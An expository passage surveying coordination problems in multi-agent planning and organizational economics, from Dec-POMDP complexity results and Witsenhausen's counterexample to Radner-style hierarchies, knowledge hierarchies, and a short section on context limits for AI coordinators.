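Computer scientists study the problem with a model called the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP, which Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*. At each step, every agent makes an observation, which may reveal only part of the state of the world, and then acts. The combined actions earn one reward for the whole group and affect the next state. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state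 and actions. "Decentralized" means that each agent knows only its own observations and actions.

A *policy* specifies an agent's action after every series of observations it could have made. The planner looks for the combination of policies with the highest expected total reward. Marschak and Radner's team problem is the single-step case.

### Two agents and a tiger

In a standard test problem, which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Whenever someone opens a door, the tiger and the treasure return to random sides. The agents can't talk or see what the other does, and the usual rewards are:

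| What the agents do | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

An agent's best action can depend more on what its partner does than on where the tiger is. Suppose an agent has heard the tiger on the left once, so it is 85% sure the tiger is there. It also knows its partner is about to open the left door. Opening the left door too gives an expected reward of −39.5, compared with −84.5 for listening and −100 for opening the right door. Normally the agent can't know what its partner is about to do, because that depends on what the partner has heard.

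With three steps, the highest expected total is 5.19, according to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014). The agents can achieve it if each listens twice and then opens a door only if both sounds it heard came from behind the other door. If they could freely share what they heard after each step, their expected total would be 13.02. So even a perfect plan leaves a coordination cost of 7.8, in addition to the effort of finding the plan.

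With four steps, an agent has one decision to make at the start, two possible situations after one sound, four after two sounds and eight after three, which makes 15 decision points. It has three actions at each, so there are 3¹⁵ possible policies. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the general formula, and the numbers grow like this:

| Steps | Decision points per agent | Policies per agent | Pairs of policies |
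|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4.8 million |
| 4 | 15 | 14 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10²⁹ |

A computer checking a billion pairs a second would need more than two days for four steps and about 12 trillion years for five. Good algorithms don't check every pair. In *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007) solved the four-step problem exactly in 72 seconds, while earlier methods had needed several hours.

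### Why one mind can plan step by step

The number of policies doesn't explain the difficulty by itself. A single controller choosing both agents' actions and hearing both sets of sounds would have even more policies, about 10⁸¹ for four steps, but it would never have to compare whole policies.

This single mind needs to know only how likely the tiger is to be on each side, which depends only on how many more sounds came from the left than from the right since anyone last opened a door. The mind could have heard 64 series of paired sounds before the last of four steps, but they reduce to seven situations. It can work out the best pair of actions for each situation at the last step, then for each situation one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

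Researchers call this summary of the evidence a *belief*, meaning a probability for each possible state. Oliehoek and colleagues explain that separate agents can't compute a joint belief because none of them knows what the others have observed and done. If they tried to model each other, they would face the same regress as two people trying to guess who will call back after their phone call drops.

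A central planner avoids this regress by choosing both policies together, but it can't choose any action in either policy without considering the rest. An agent that has heard "left, left" doesn't know which of four series its partner has heard, so its action has to work well on average with the partner's responses to all four. Each of those responses has to work well with the first agent's responses to everything it might have heard.

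### From polynomial time to provably intractable

Planning for one agent that sees the whole state takes *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) gives this power as four, so doubling the numbers of states, actions and steps all at once multiplies the work by about 16.

If the agent sees only part of the state, exact planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

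Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that computing a plan is NEXP-complete with only two agents. This makes it at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be written down and checked in exponential time. It provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, and if a widely held conjecture is true, the worst cases take longer than exponential time.

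| Who acts, and what they see | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| One agent sees the whole state | Polynomial time |
| One agent sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two agents see the whole state between them, but can't share | NEXP-complete |
| Two agents see only part of the state between them | NEXP-complete |

These results are for plans with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. The two-agent problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the whole state. In that case, a single agent with both sets of observations could plan in polynomial time, so the added difficulty comes entirely from dividing the observations between two agents.

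If the plan has no time limit, no algorithm can find the best policies in every case. But as Bernstein and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper, this is already true of one agent that sees only part of the state, so it doesn't result from having several agents.

### Hiding a huge puzzle in a short conversation

The proof turns a known NEXP-complete puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to cover a square board with tiles, with a particular type in the corner, while following rules about which types can go side by side or one above the other. It is hard because a short description can specify an enormous board. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 board has more than a million squares, but writing its side length takes only eleven binary digits.

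In the planning problem, two agents are questioned separately. Each learns the location of one randomly chosen square and must name a tile for it. If both have the same square, they must name the same tile, and if their squares are neighbours, the tiles must fit together. Any mistake earns a negative reward and nothing earns a positive one, so the agents' expected total is zero only if they never make a mistake.

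A single agent that saw both squares could name any two tiles that fit together, without knowing how to tile the rest of the board. But an agent that doesn't know its partner's square has to name a tile that fits its partner's tile, whichever square the partner has. The only way to guarantee this is for both agents to answer from the same correct tiling of the whole board. So determining whether the agents can get a perfect score also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

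The hardest part of the proof is keeping the planning problem small. If the state recorded both squares, it would need a separate value for every pair of locations on the board. Bernstein and colleagues instead make the agents name their tiles and then repeat their locations digit by digit, while the process tracks whether the squares are the same or adjacent. To stop the agents lying, the process stores one randomly chosen digit of each location and penalizes an agent that repeats it wrongly. Neither agent knows which of its own digits is being checked.

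The exchange takes 44 steps on the board with a million squares. Doubling the board's side length quadruples the number of squares but adds only four steps.

### Actions that also carry information

Decades earlier, Witsenhausen (1968) had described a small version of this difficulty in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*. The problem has two controllers and one number. The first controller sees the number exactly and can shift it. The second sees the shifted number only through random noise with a variance of 1, and can subtract any amount from it without penalty. Their shared penalty is *k*² times the square of the shift, plus the square of whatever is left at the end.

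A single controller that remembered the original number would first leave it unchanged and then subtract it exactly, at zero cost. Any cost incurred by two controllers is therefore a coordination cost.

Witsenhausen disproved a conjecture that problems like this, with bell-shaped randomness and squared costs, always have a linear rule as their best solution. The conjecture is true for one controller with perfect memory but can fail for two. Suppose the number has a standard deviation of 10 and *k* is 0.1. The best pair of linear rules has an expected cost of 0.99. If the first controller instead moves every positive number to +10 and every negative number to −10, the second can almost always tell which of the two it was, despite the noise, and subtract it. The expected cost falls to about 0.40.

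The first controller's shift is both an action and a message, the possibility Mahajan and colleagues warned about. Witsenhausen could improve on his own solution by using more than two landing points, and his computer experiments suggested that the problem has many solutions that no small change improves.

Witsenhausen proved that a best solution exists but didn't know what it was. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) later proved in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* that a version with whole numbers is NP-complete. A good answer to a problem in this class can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that one can't always be found quickly. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) solves the original problem numerically. In its results, linear rules are best for some values of the costs and variances, and nonlinear rules are best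 for others. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) is about exactly where the best rule changes from linear to nonlinear.

### Two sensors with one bit each

Planning can be hard even when no agent's action affects what the others see. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, studied two sensors that each take a reading and send a 0 or 1 to a centre. The centre raises an alarm only if both send 1. The planner must choose which readings make each sensor send 1, so that the centre makes as few mistakes as possible.

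Choosing the best alarm rules for two sensors that each see only their own reading is NP-complete, even when someone who saw both readings would never make a mistake. The problem becomes easy if the sensors' readings are independent given the true situation. The best rule for each sensor is then a threshold on how strongly its reading favours an alarm. With 20 possible readings per sensor, the planner has to compare only 441 pairs of threshold rules, rather than the roughly one trillion pairs of rules possible without independence. Independence is a reasonable assumption if the sensors are looking for a known signal in unrelated noise, but it usually fails if the signal is unknown.

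Tsitsiklis and Athans also considered agents that can't communicate and must choose an acceptable combination of actions every time. It is easy to work out whether two agents with two options each can do this. The problem becomes NP-complete if one agent has a third option or if a third agent joins.

Planning with a short list of separate options is much harder than the two-person example with sites and mismatches. There, the payoff rose smoothly to a single peak, and finding the best rules took a few lines of algebra. With separate options, the payoff doesn't have this shape, and a planner may find many person-by-person optimal pairs with no simple way to tell which is best.

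They advised letting agents send some messages that aren't strictly necessary. These messages might not improve decisions, but they could save a lot of planning.

### When planning gets easier

If communication is free and instant, the agents can share every observation before each action. According to Oliehoek and colleagues, Pynadath and Tambe proved in 2002 that this is optimal. The group can then plan as one agent, but that agent's problem is still PSPACE-complete if the combined observations don't reveal the full state.

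This seems to conflict with Goldman and Zilberstein's finding, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, that adding communication didn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. The likely explanation is that sending a message can carry a penalty. If that penalty can be any size, the problem includes cases where messages aren't worth sending, so its worst cases are at least as hard as planning for agents that can't communicate.

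Goldman and Zilberstein found easier problems among those where agents rarely affect each other. For example, two rovers exploring different parts of Mars might neither change each other's surroundings nor affect what the other sees, but the value of one rover's samples could still depend on what the other collects. If each rover also sees its own situation fully, planning drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein also gave polynomial-time algorithms for some problems of this kind where the agents have to reach a goal. But they proved that having a goal doesn't make planning easier without this kind of independence.

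*Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) shows how easily these reductions in difficulty are lost. If the rovers' rewards are separate but their actions can affect each other's situations, the problem is NEXP-complete again. It can stay that hard even if they affect each other only through particular events, such as one rover finishing a task that the other needs. The difficulty drops to NP only if the number of these dependencies grows with the logarithm of the number of states. Planners therefore have a reason to divide work into parts that seldom interact, apart from any benefit once the work begins.

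### Settling for a good plan

All these results concern worst cases. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that average performance may matter more in practice but is harder to analyse. Most groups would also be happy with a nearly optimal plan.

Finding a plan within a fixed small margin of the best is still NEXP-hard, Koops, Junges and Jansen report in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A* (2024), citing *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) by Rabinovich and colleagues. Approximation can be hard for one agent too. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), even some simple kinds of one-agent policy, such as those that always respond to an observation in the same way, have no efficient approximation method unless P equals NP.

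Therefore, no efficient method can guarantee a nearly optimal plan for every problem, but a method can still do well on many. Koops and colleagues limited each agent's memory to its last few observations and discarded unpromising plans early. To judge the results, they also calculated an upper limit on how well any plan could perform, by assuming that the agents periodically learned the true state.

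| Test problem | Steps | Best plan they found | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Two agents and a tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Meeting on a grid | 20 | 14.69 | 17.13 |

The box-pushing plan is within 1% of the best possible, and the calculation took under seven minutes. The gaps of 14% to 17% on the other two problems are harder to interpret, because the plans could be poor or the ceilings too high. Koops and colleagues found the grid difficult because the best long plans require actions that look bad in the short run. All three problems are small compared with those that real organizations face.

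More recent methods mostly exploit special structure or restrict the policies they consider. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) presents a solver for large problems in which actions have predictable results. It builds on an older method that looks for person-by-person optimal policies, so it can stop at a mediocre plan, as Arrow's two managers could. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) presents a search method that is guaranteed to converge, but it uses policies based on a limited summary of each agent's history, and the best of these may fall short of the true optimum.

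Agents can also learn a plan from experience. Team-Imitate-Synchronize, a 2022 method that Koops and colleagues describe, first learns a policy for the whole team as if a single controller ran it. It then trains separate agents to imitate that policy and adjusts their timing. The first stage avoids the hardest part of the planning problem, but an agent can't fully copy the controller when the controller's choices depend on something only the agent's partner has seen. In the three-step tiger problem, the controller would average 13.02, and no pair of imitators could average more than 5.19 without communicating.

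## How far does one coordinator's attention stretch?

A group can't act on what its members know until someone has read their reports, and one person can read only so much in a day. Economists long suspected that this limits the size of firms. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1996) quotes a 1934 passage in which Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm can't expand its coordinating ability along with everything else. In his view, coordinating means comparing each decision with all the others, so every decision has to "pass through a single brain".

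Managers can share the reading, however. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) asked how many managers an organization needs to process information and how long they take to reach an answer. Each manager in his model can read only one item per period, either a raw report or a colleague's result, and adds it to a running result. The method works for tasks whose parts can combine in any grouping, such as adding up sales or finding the best of many projects.

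### A million reports

Suppose *P* managers have to combine *N* reports. Together they can read at most *P* reports per period. After ⌊*N*/*P*⌋ periods (the brackets mean rounding down), each manager has one running total, and *N* mod *P* reports are left over. In each further period, a manager can combine his total with one other item, so the number of separate items can at best halve. The shortest possible delay is therefore

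⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *N* mod *P*)⌉

where the second pair of brackets means rounding up.

*Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty* (Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, 2001) gives an example with ten numbers and two managers. Each manager reads five numbers, then one reads the other's total, which takes six periods, as the formula predicts. If *N* reports divide evenly among *P* managers and *P* is a power of 2, the formula becomes *N*/*P* + log₂ *P*, the version in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003).

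| Managers | Periods to combine a million reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100,004 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 100,000 | 27 |
| 500,000 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 21 |

The first thousand managers make the group almost a thousand times faster, but beyond about half a million, adding more makes no difference. The minimum delay grows very slowly with the amount of information, so two million reports would take only one more period.

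Sharing the work also adds to it, because someone has to read every manager's total except the final one. A group of 500,000 managers reads 1.5 million items, 50% more than one person working alone would.

### Why the fastest hierarchy is lopsided

Suppose eight managers have 56 reports to read. In the fastest arrangement, all eight, including the one who will end up in charge, begin by reading seven reports each. Managers 2, 4, 6 and 8 then pass their results to managers 1, 3, 5 and 7. Next, manager 3 passes its results to manager 1, and manager 7 passes its results to manager 5. Finally, manager 5 passes its results to manager 1, who finishes ten periods after the start.

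Manager 1 now has three direct subordinates of very different rank. Manager 2 has nobody below him, manager 3 has one person and manager 5 has three. Garicano and Prat explain that this uneven arrangement keeps everyone busy. In a tidier hierarchy, the people at the top would sit idle while those at the bottom read the raw reports.

Schulte and Grüner added the possibility of mistakes. In their model, managers look for the best of several alternatives by comparing two at a time, and sometimes discard the better one. The next table applies the model to 56 alternatives, with a 5% chance of a mistake in each comparison.

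| Arrangement | Periods | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| One manager reads everything | 56 | 32% |
| Eight managers, fastest hierarchy | 10 | 71% |
| One head over seven readers | 15 | 66% |
| Seven managers, two subordinates for each one above the bottom | 18 | 63% |

Schulte and Grüner prove that the fastest hierarchy also makes better choices than the two balanced hierarchies, whatever the number of alternatives and the chance of a mistake. The lone manager does badly because an alternative he reads early has to survive up to 55 comparisons, while no alternative in the fastest hierarchy has to survive more than nine.

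But this advantage comes from the order of the comparisons, which doesn't require a group. The managers in the model can remember only one alternative at a time. A lone manager with a notebook could run a knockout tournament, also with 55 comparisons, and would choose the best alternative 74% of the time, though he would take longer. The model also makes mistakes equally likely whether two alternatives are nearly equal or far apart, which probably exaggerates the harm mistakes do.

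Real organization charts are rarely this lopsided, possibly because managers differ in ability. Prat (1997), in *Hierarchies of processors with endogenous capacity*, models an organization that can pay higher wages for managers who can handle more information. Such an organization tends to put its most capable managers at the top, and subordinates no longer skip levels when they report.

### When reports keep arriving

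Radner's fastest hierarchy suits a single batch of reports. If new batches keep arriving, an organization may care more about throughput, the amount of work it finishes per unit of time. Garicano and Prat compare three ways of handling batches of four reports:

| Arrangement | Delay | Periods between batches | Items read per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manager | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Two managers, one reporting to the other | 3 | 3 | 5 |
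| Two readers and a head | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The pair has the shortest delay. The group of three can start a new batch most often, and it is the kind of hierarchy that performs best in Bolton and Dewatripont's model.

Yet the three managers would finish more batches without a hierarchy. If each took every third batch and processed it alone, the delay would still be four periods, but together they would finish three batches every four periods instead of two. So high throughput alone doesn't explain why they should work together.

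Bolton and Dewatripont (1994), in *The Firm as a Communication Network*, give specialization as the reason. People absorb information faster when they concentrate on one type, and working together is worthwhile if this saves more time than they spend reading each other's results. In the example, the hierarchy uses six periods of managers' time on each batch and a lone manager uses four, so specialization would have to cut reading time by a third for the hierarchy to match the lone manager. Bolton and Dewatripont also find that people in an efficient network delegate to subordinates only when overloaded.

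### Deciding on less information

In Geanakoplos and Milgrom's 1991 model, which Garicano and Prat summarize, managers divide resources among the units below them but have limited time to study those units. An organization hires more managers to study each unit more closely. It hires the most when managers' ability is middling, because poor managers aren't worth their wages and a few excellent ones can do nearly all the useful work.

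In an example from Van Zandt's *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem* (1994), each manager can read only three figures besides his own budget. With *r* managers, the organization can still divide resources perfectly among 2*r* + 1 shops, so half a million managers could serve a million shops. But this requires accurate totals for every division, which are simply available in the example. If managers can see figures only for individual shops, and the hierarchy has to be balanced, the head of a very large firm can study only a tiny part of it. Geanakoplos and Milgrom show that the firm then has a best size.

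Van Zandt and Radner object that a person is really limited by how much he can learn in a given time. With enough time, one person, or several generations in succession, could do almost any calculation a group can do. That would be enough if the facts didn't change while they worked.

### Old news

Meagher and colleagues study a firm that has to keep track of one changing number. Each reading of the number has a random error with variance 1, and the number itself drifts by a random amount with variance *v* every period. Averaging *n* readings reduces the variance of the error to 1/*n*. But even if managers are free and share all data instantly, adding up the readings takes log₂ *n* periods, rounded up, and the number keeps drifting in the meantime. If the firm takes new readings every period and uses only the latest completed average, its expected squared error is

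1/*n* + *v*⌈log₂ *n*⌉

| Drift per period (*v*) | Best number of readings | Error with that number | Error with a million readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 0.076 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 0.425 | 2.000 |

When the drift is 0.1, a firm that averages a million readings does worse than one that uses a single current reading, which has an error of 1. If the drift is above 0.5, the firm shouldn't average at all.

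Faster change favours a smaller staff, even when managers cost nothing. If managers have to be paid, a small staff is also best when very little changes, because a few people can keep up. Large staffs are most useful when the rate of change is moderate.

Van Zandt and Radner found a more extreme case, in which one manager should make each decision alone even though additional managers are free. Reading a subordinate's report takes time the manager could spend on current information. When events move quickly, he may prefer today's newspaper to a subordinate's summary of the last five days.

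In a later version of the paper, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) examine whether delay can limit the size of a firm that has to forecast the total demand of many sales offices. A large firm can do worse than several small ones, even if it splits into divisions that copy what the small firms do. Each division would have only its own forecast, so someone would have to add the forecasts together, and by then the information would be older than a small firm's.

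But delay doesn't always limit a firm's size. A large firm can combine fresh information about some offices with older information about others, and it gains when independent ups and downs in demand cancel out. Van Zandt and Radner find that average costs can keep falling as the firm grows, eventually rise, or be lowest at an intermediate size, depending on the statistical assumptions.

### Letting divisions decide

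An organization can also reduce delay by deciding more things locally. Van Zandt's 1994 paper compares a central office that allocates resources directly to every shop with one that allocates them to divisions, which then divide them among their own shops. With 1,024 shops, a central office that decides everything acts on information 14 periods old. With 32 divisions of 32 shops each, the divisions act on information only nine periods old, but the central office's information is 18 periods old because it has to wait for the divisions' figures. Total calculation also rises by about 4%.

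Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (2002) gives a formula for the value of these decisions. In the next table, 100% is the value of allocating resources with perfectly current information about every shop.

| Who allocates resources | Information loses 1% of its value per period | Information loses 5% of its value per period |
|---|---|---|
| The centre decides everything | 87% | 49% |
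| 32 divisions and a centre | 91% | 62% |
| 32 independent divisions, no centre | 89% | 61% |

Local decisions matter much more when information goes out of date quickly. Most of the benefit comes from moving resources between shops in the same division, so the centre adds only one or two percentage points. If running the centre costs more than that, the divisions should become separate organizations. Van Zandt proves that this happens in any large enough hierarchy whose managers are paid, and at a smaller size when the environment changes faster.

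The model probably overstates how large an organization should be, since it leaves out trade between independent organizations. Such trade would reduce their need for a centre even further.

### Attention and supervision in real firms

Van Zandt also finds that faster managers, perhaps aided by better information technology, should make organizations larger and more centralized. The evidence that Van Zandt and Radner cite in 1999 points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked information technology to smaller firms in 1994, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt found in 1998 that firms with more demand for information technology tended to be more decentralized. One explanation is that the technology also speeds up a firm's competitors, so the firm's environment changes faster. That could be right, but it makes the theory hard to test because either result would then fit.

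Other evidence fits the theory better. Rajan and Wulf studied the flattening of American firms and reported in 2006 that a major reason for decentralizing was to decide and act faster. Bloom, Van Reenen and Sadun found in 2010 that firms were more decentralized in more competitive markets, where delay presumably does more harm.

It is hard to infer the limits of a coordinator's attention from the span of control, the number of members whose work one coordinator directs or helps, because incentive conflict also limits the span. Suppose a manager has 40 hours a week and spends four on each subordinate: one reading reports, one planning and two checking that the subordinate is working. He can manage ten people. If they all shared his goals, he could stop checking and manage twenty. The limit of twenty would reflect his attention, and the gap between ten and twenty would reflect incentive conflict,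 but an organization chart would show only that he manages ten people.

For the same reason, a wider span doesn't prove that managers have become better at absorbing information. They may have found an easier way to monitor people, or started paying them for results. The span can also depend on how often subordinates need help.

Even models without incentive conflict differ on where spans should be widest. In Van Zandt's work, spans tend to narrow towards the bottom of the hierarchy. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) studies organizations that coordinate employees to avoid duplicated effort, and gives conditions under which spans narrow towards the top. Wide spans at the top of an organization chart are therefore weak evidence about how much attention its managers have.

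### A coordinator with a finite context

An AI model that coordinates other agents has a similar problem. Their reports have to fit into its context, which holds a limited number of tokens (words and word fragments). If the context holds a million tokens and each report takes 1,000, then 1,000 reports would fill it, leaving no room for the coordinator's instructions or its own work.

This limit is closer to Geanakoplos and Milgrom's than to Radner's. A model can take in a long context far faster than a person could read it, so the main constraint is how much fits. With a million agents, 1,000 intermediate coordinators could each summarize 1,000 reports for one at the top. If each summary is as long as a single report, it has room for only about one token per original report. That is enough to give a total or name the best project, but not to check whether a million parts fit together. An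 AI executive could avoid this compression by absorbing a whole firm's knowledge, but only if it had room to store it all.

A full context can also make a model less reliable, because it may miss or confuse details that it would handle correctly in a shorter text. The best span depends on how quickly accuracy falls as the context fills. Suppose a coordinator that reads 1,000 reports passes on a crucial fact 90% of the time. With a million agents, a fact from one of them passes through two levels of coordinators and reaches the top 81% of the time. Coordinators that read only ten reports each would need six levels. If each of them passes on the fact 99% of the time, the fact reaches the top 94% of the time, but if each passes it on 96% of the time, that drops to 78%. The two designs are equally reliable when the coordinators with short contexts miss the fact about 3.5% of the time.

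The narrower design needs about 111,000 coordinators instead of 1,001, far too many for a human firm. But most of them have very little to read, and total reading rises by only 11%. If the price of running AI copies depends mainly on how much they read, narrow spans could be a cheap way to improve reliability, provided the extra levels don't add too much delay.

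## How does a problem reach the member who can solve it?

Any manager with time to spare can add up sales figures, but a hard problem has to reach someone who knows how to solve it. This is easy if the problem has an obvious label. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an electrical problem, which people take to an electrician.

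It is often unclear at first who can solve a problem. A caller to a computer helpline may know only that the screen is blank. The cause could be a loose cable or a rare fault, and someone has to investigate to find out whether an expert is needed. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, showed that a hierarchy is a natural solution when it is hard to match problems with people who can solve them. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a specialist. The specialist solves some of these and passes on the others, and this continues until each problem is solved or reaches the top.

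Workers need help less often when they learn the common problems and specialists learn the rare ones. If 80% of problems are routine and 20% are exceptions, workers who know the routine ones ask for help with 20% of problems, while workers who know only the exceptions would ask for help with 80%.

### How many workers can one helper serve?

Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and solves a share *F* of problems alone. Each worker then asks 1 − *F* questions per period on average. If each question takes up a fraction *h* of a helper's period, *n* workers need *nh*(1 − *F*) periods of help. A helper has one period to give, so the largest number of workers a helper can serve is

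*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *F*))

If a question takes a helper a tenth of a period and workers solve 80% of problems alone, one helper can serve 50 workers. If they solve 95%, one helper can serve 200, because they ask a quarter as many questions. If each question takes twice as long, these numbers drop to 25 and 100. The helper spends this time even on questions she can't answer, since she has to understand a problem before she knows whether she can solve it.

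If 50 workers can each solve 80% of their problems alone and a helper can solve 99%, the group solves 49.5 problems per period. If all 51 people worked alone with the workers' knowledge, they would solve 40.8. A single mind with the helper's knowledge and the time of all 51 would solve 50.5. The coordination cost is therefore about one problem per period, which the helper could have solved if she weren't answering questions.

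The group could avoid referring problems to a helper by teaching everyone what she knows, but learning takes effort too. Garicano and Prat explain that a person working alone should learn to solve a problem only if it comes up often enough to justify the effort. A helper with 50 workers can use the same knowledge on 50 people's problems, so it is worth learning to solve problems up to 50 times rarer.

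A large group may need several levels of helpers. The next table applies the formula to a million workers, with *h* = 0.1.

| Level | Problems solved by this level or a lower one | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 80% | 1,000,000 |
| First helpers | 95% | 20,000 |
| Second helpers | 99% | 5,000 |
| Third helpers | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The 26,000 helpers add only 2.6% to the size of the group. There are 50 workers for each first helper, but only four first helpers for each second helper and five second helpers for each third helper. All the helpers work at the same speed, so second and third helpers serve fewer people only because each of those people passes on more questions.

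### Cheaper questions and cheaper knowledge

Bloom and colleagues contrast ambassadors with nurses. A century ago, an ambassador had to decide important matters alone because it was so hard to consult the government at home. Easier communication has moved most of those decisions back to the capital. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor, because technology has made medical information easier to get.

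Workers trade off learning more, which takes training time, against asking more, which takes a helper's time. When communication takes less time, workers ask more and learn less, so more problems go up the hierarchy. If learning becomes faster instead, they learn more and solve more problems themselves.

Suppose each extra week of training removes the same fraction of a worker's remaining questions, and the helper's pay and knowledge stay the same. It is then best to train the worker until one more week would cost as much as the helper's time it saves.

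| Change | Problems workers solve alone | Workers per helper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50 |
| Questions take half as long, training stays the same | 80% | 100 |
| Questions take half as long, training adjusts | 60% | 50 |
| Training costs half as much and adjusts | 90% | 100 |

Faster communication doubles the helper's span at first. But once the group cuts training in response, workers ask twice as many questions and the span returns to 50. The two effects cancel exactly only because of the assumption about training, and under other assumptions the span could rise or fall. In the model in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2005), where people differ in ability and wages adjust, faster communication widens spans and adds levels to the hierarchy.

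### Do real organizations work this way?

Law offices are well suited to studying this question because their main inputs are people's time and knowledge. Garicano and Hubbard (2005), in *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market*, studied thousands of US law offices using 1992 census data. They expected lawyers in larger markets to specialize more and know their fields more deeply, which would make it worthwhile for each expert to support more junior lawyers.

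After controlling for differences in local businesses and population, the share of lawyers working in offices with at least one associate was 4.3 percentage points higher in counties with twice the employment. The share who were associates was 3.5 points higher, while the share who were partners in such offices didn't differ significantly. Partners with associates therefore had more of them in larger markets.

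Garicano and Hubbard checked whether the pattern arises because clients in big cities have harder cases. They looked only at small, isolated markets, where the mix of clients didn't seem to vary with market size, and found the same pattern. They also point out that 11% of offices had exactly one associate, which is hard to explain if partners exist mainly to coordinate a team of associates or run a contest between them.

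Garicano and Hubbard (2007), in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, later estimated that hierarchies raise lawyers' output by at least 30%, compared with offices where lawyers don't divide work by difficulty. They call the effect substantial but not dramatic, and say it isn't larger because legal problems are diverse and their solutions tend to be customized. The estimate comes from fitting the theory to data on lawyers' earnings and organization, so its accuracy depends on the theory's accuracy.

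*The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2012) tested the prediction that when a growing firm adds a level of management, it pays everyone below that level less. The reasoning is that the new managers take over the hardest problems, so the employees below them need less knowledge. The data covered French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007, which accounted for about 91% of the sector's value added. The study sorted employees by occupation into up to four levels, from clerks and manual workers to chief executives.

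In firms that added a level, average pay in the existing levels fell by 13.7% relative to the general trend, while in firms that dropped a level it rose by 13.6%. Firms that grew without adding a level raised pay at every level. Most theories of firm growth predict that pay rises in any growing firm, so the fall in pay at firms that added a level is good evidence that the number of levels matters.

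A fall in average pay after a firm adds a level is weaker evidence that people learned less. If a firm has two supervisors, earning €20 and €30 an hour, and promotes the higher-paid one to a new senior level, average pay among supervisors falls from €25 to €20, although neither of them knows any less. When firms went from three levels to four, pay fell by less than 1% among workers but by about 18% among senior staff, just below the new level. The theory predicts a larger fall near the top, but promoting senior staff to the new level would also produce one.

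Bloom and colleagues tested whether communication and information technology have opposite effects. They combined a 2006 telephone survey of plant managers with data on the software their firms used, for about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and products in firms with enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which bring a company's data together in one place. They had less freedom in firms with internal data networks, which make it easier to consult headquarters. Where workers had software for computer-aided design and manufacturing, they had more control over their own work and their managers supervised more people directly. The networks had no significant effect on either.

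ERP and networks had opposite effects, which helps rule out two other explanations. If the technology mattered mainly because it helped headquarters monitor its managers, both should have reduced the managers' freedom. If it mattered mainly because it helped plants coordinate with each other, both should have increased that freedom.

But the effects were small. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of firms with ERP went with an increase of 0.038 standard deviations in plant managers' freedom, and a similar increase in networks went with a decrease of 0.040. Firms that already gave managers more freedom might also have been quicker to buy ERP. To address this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP supplier, SAP, is based, because nearby firms were more likely to adopt ERP. The estimated effect of ERP became much larger, but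 also much less precise.

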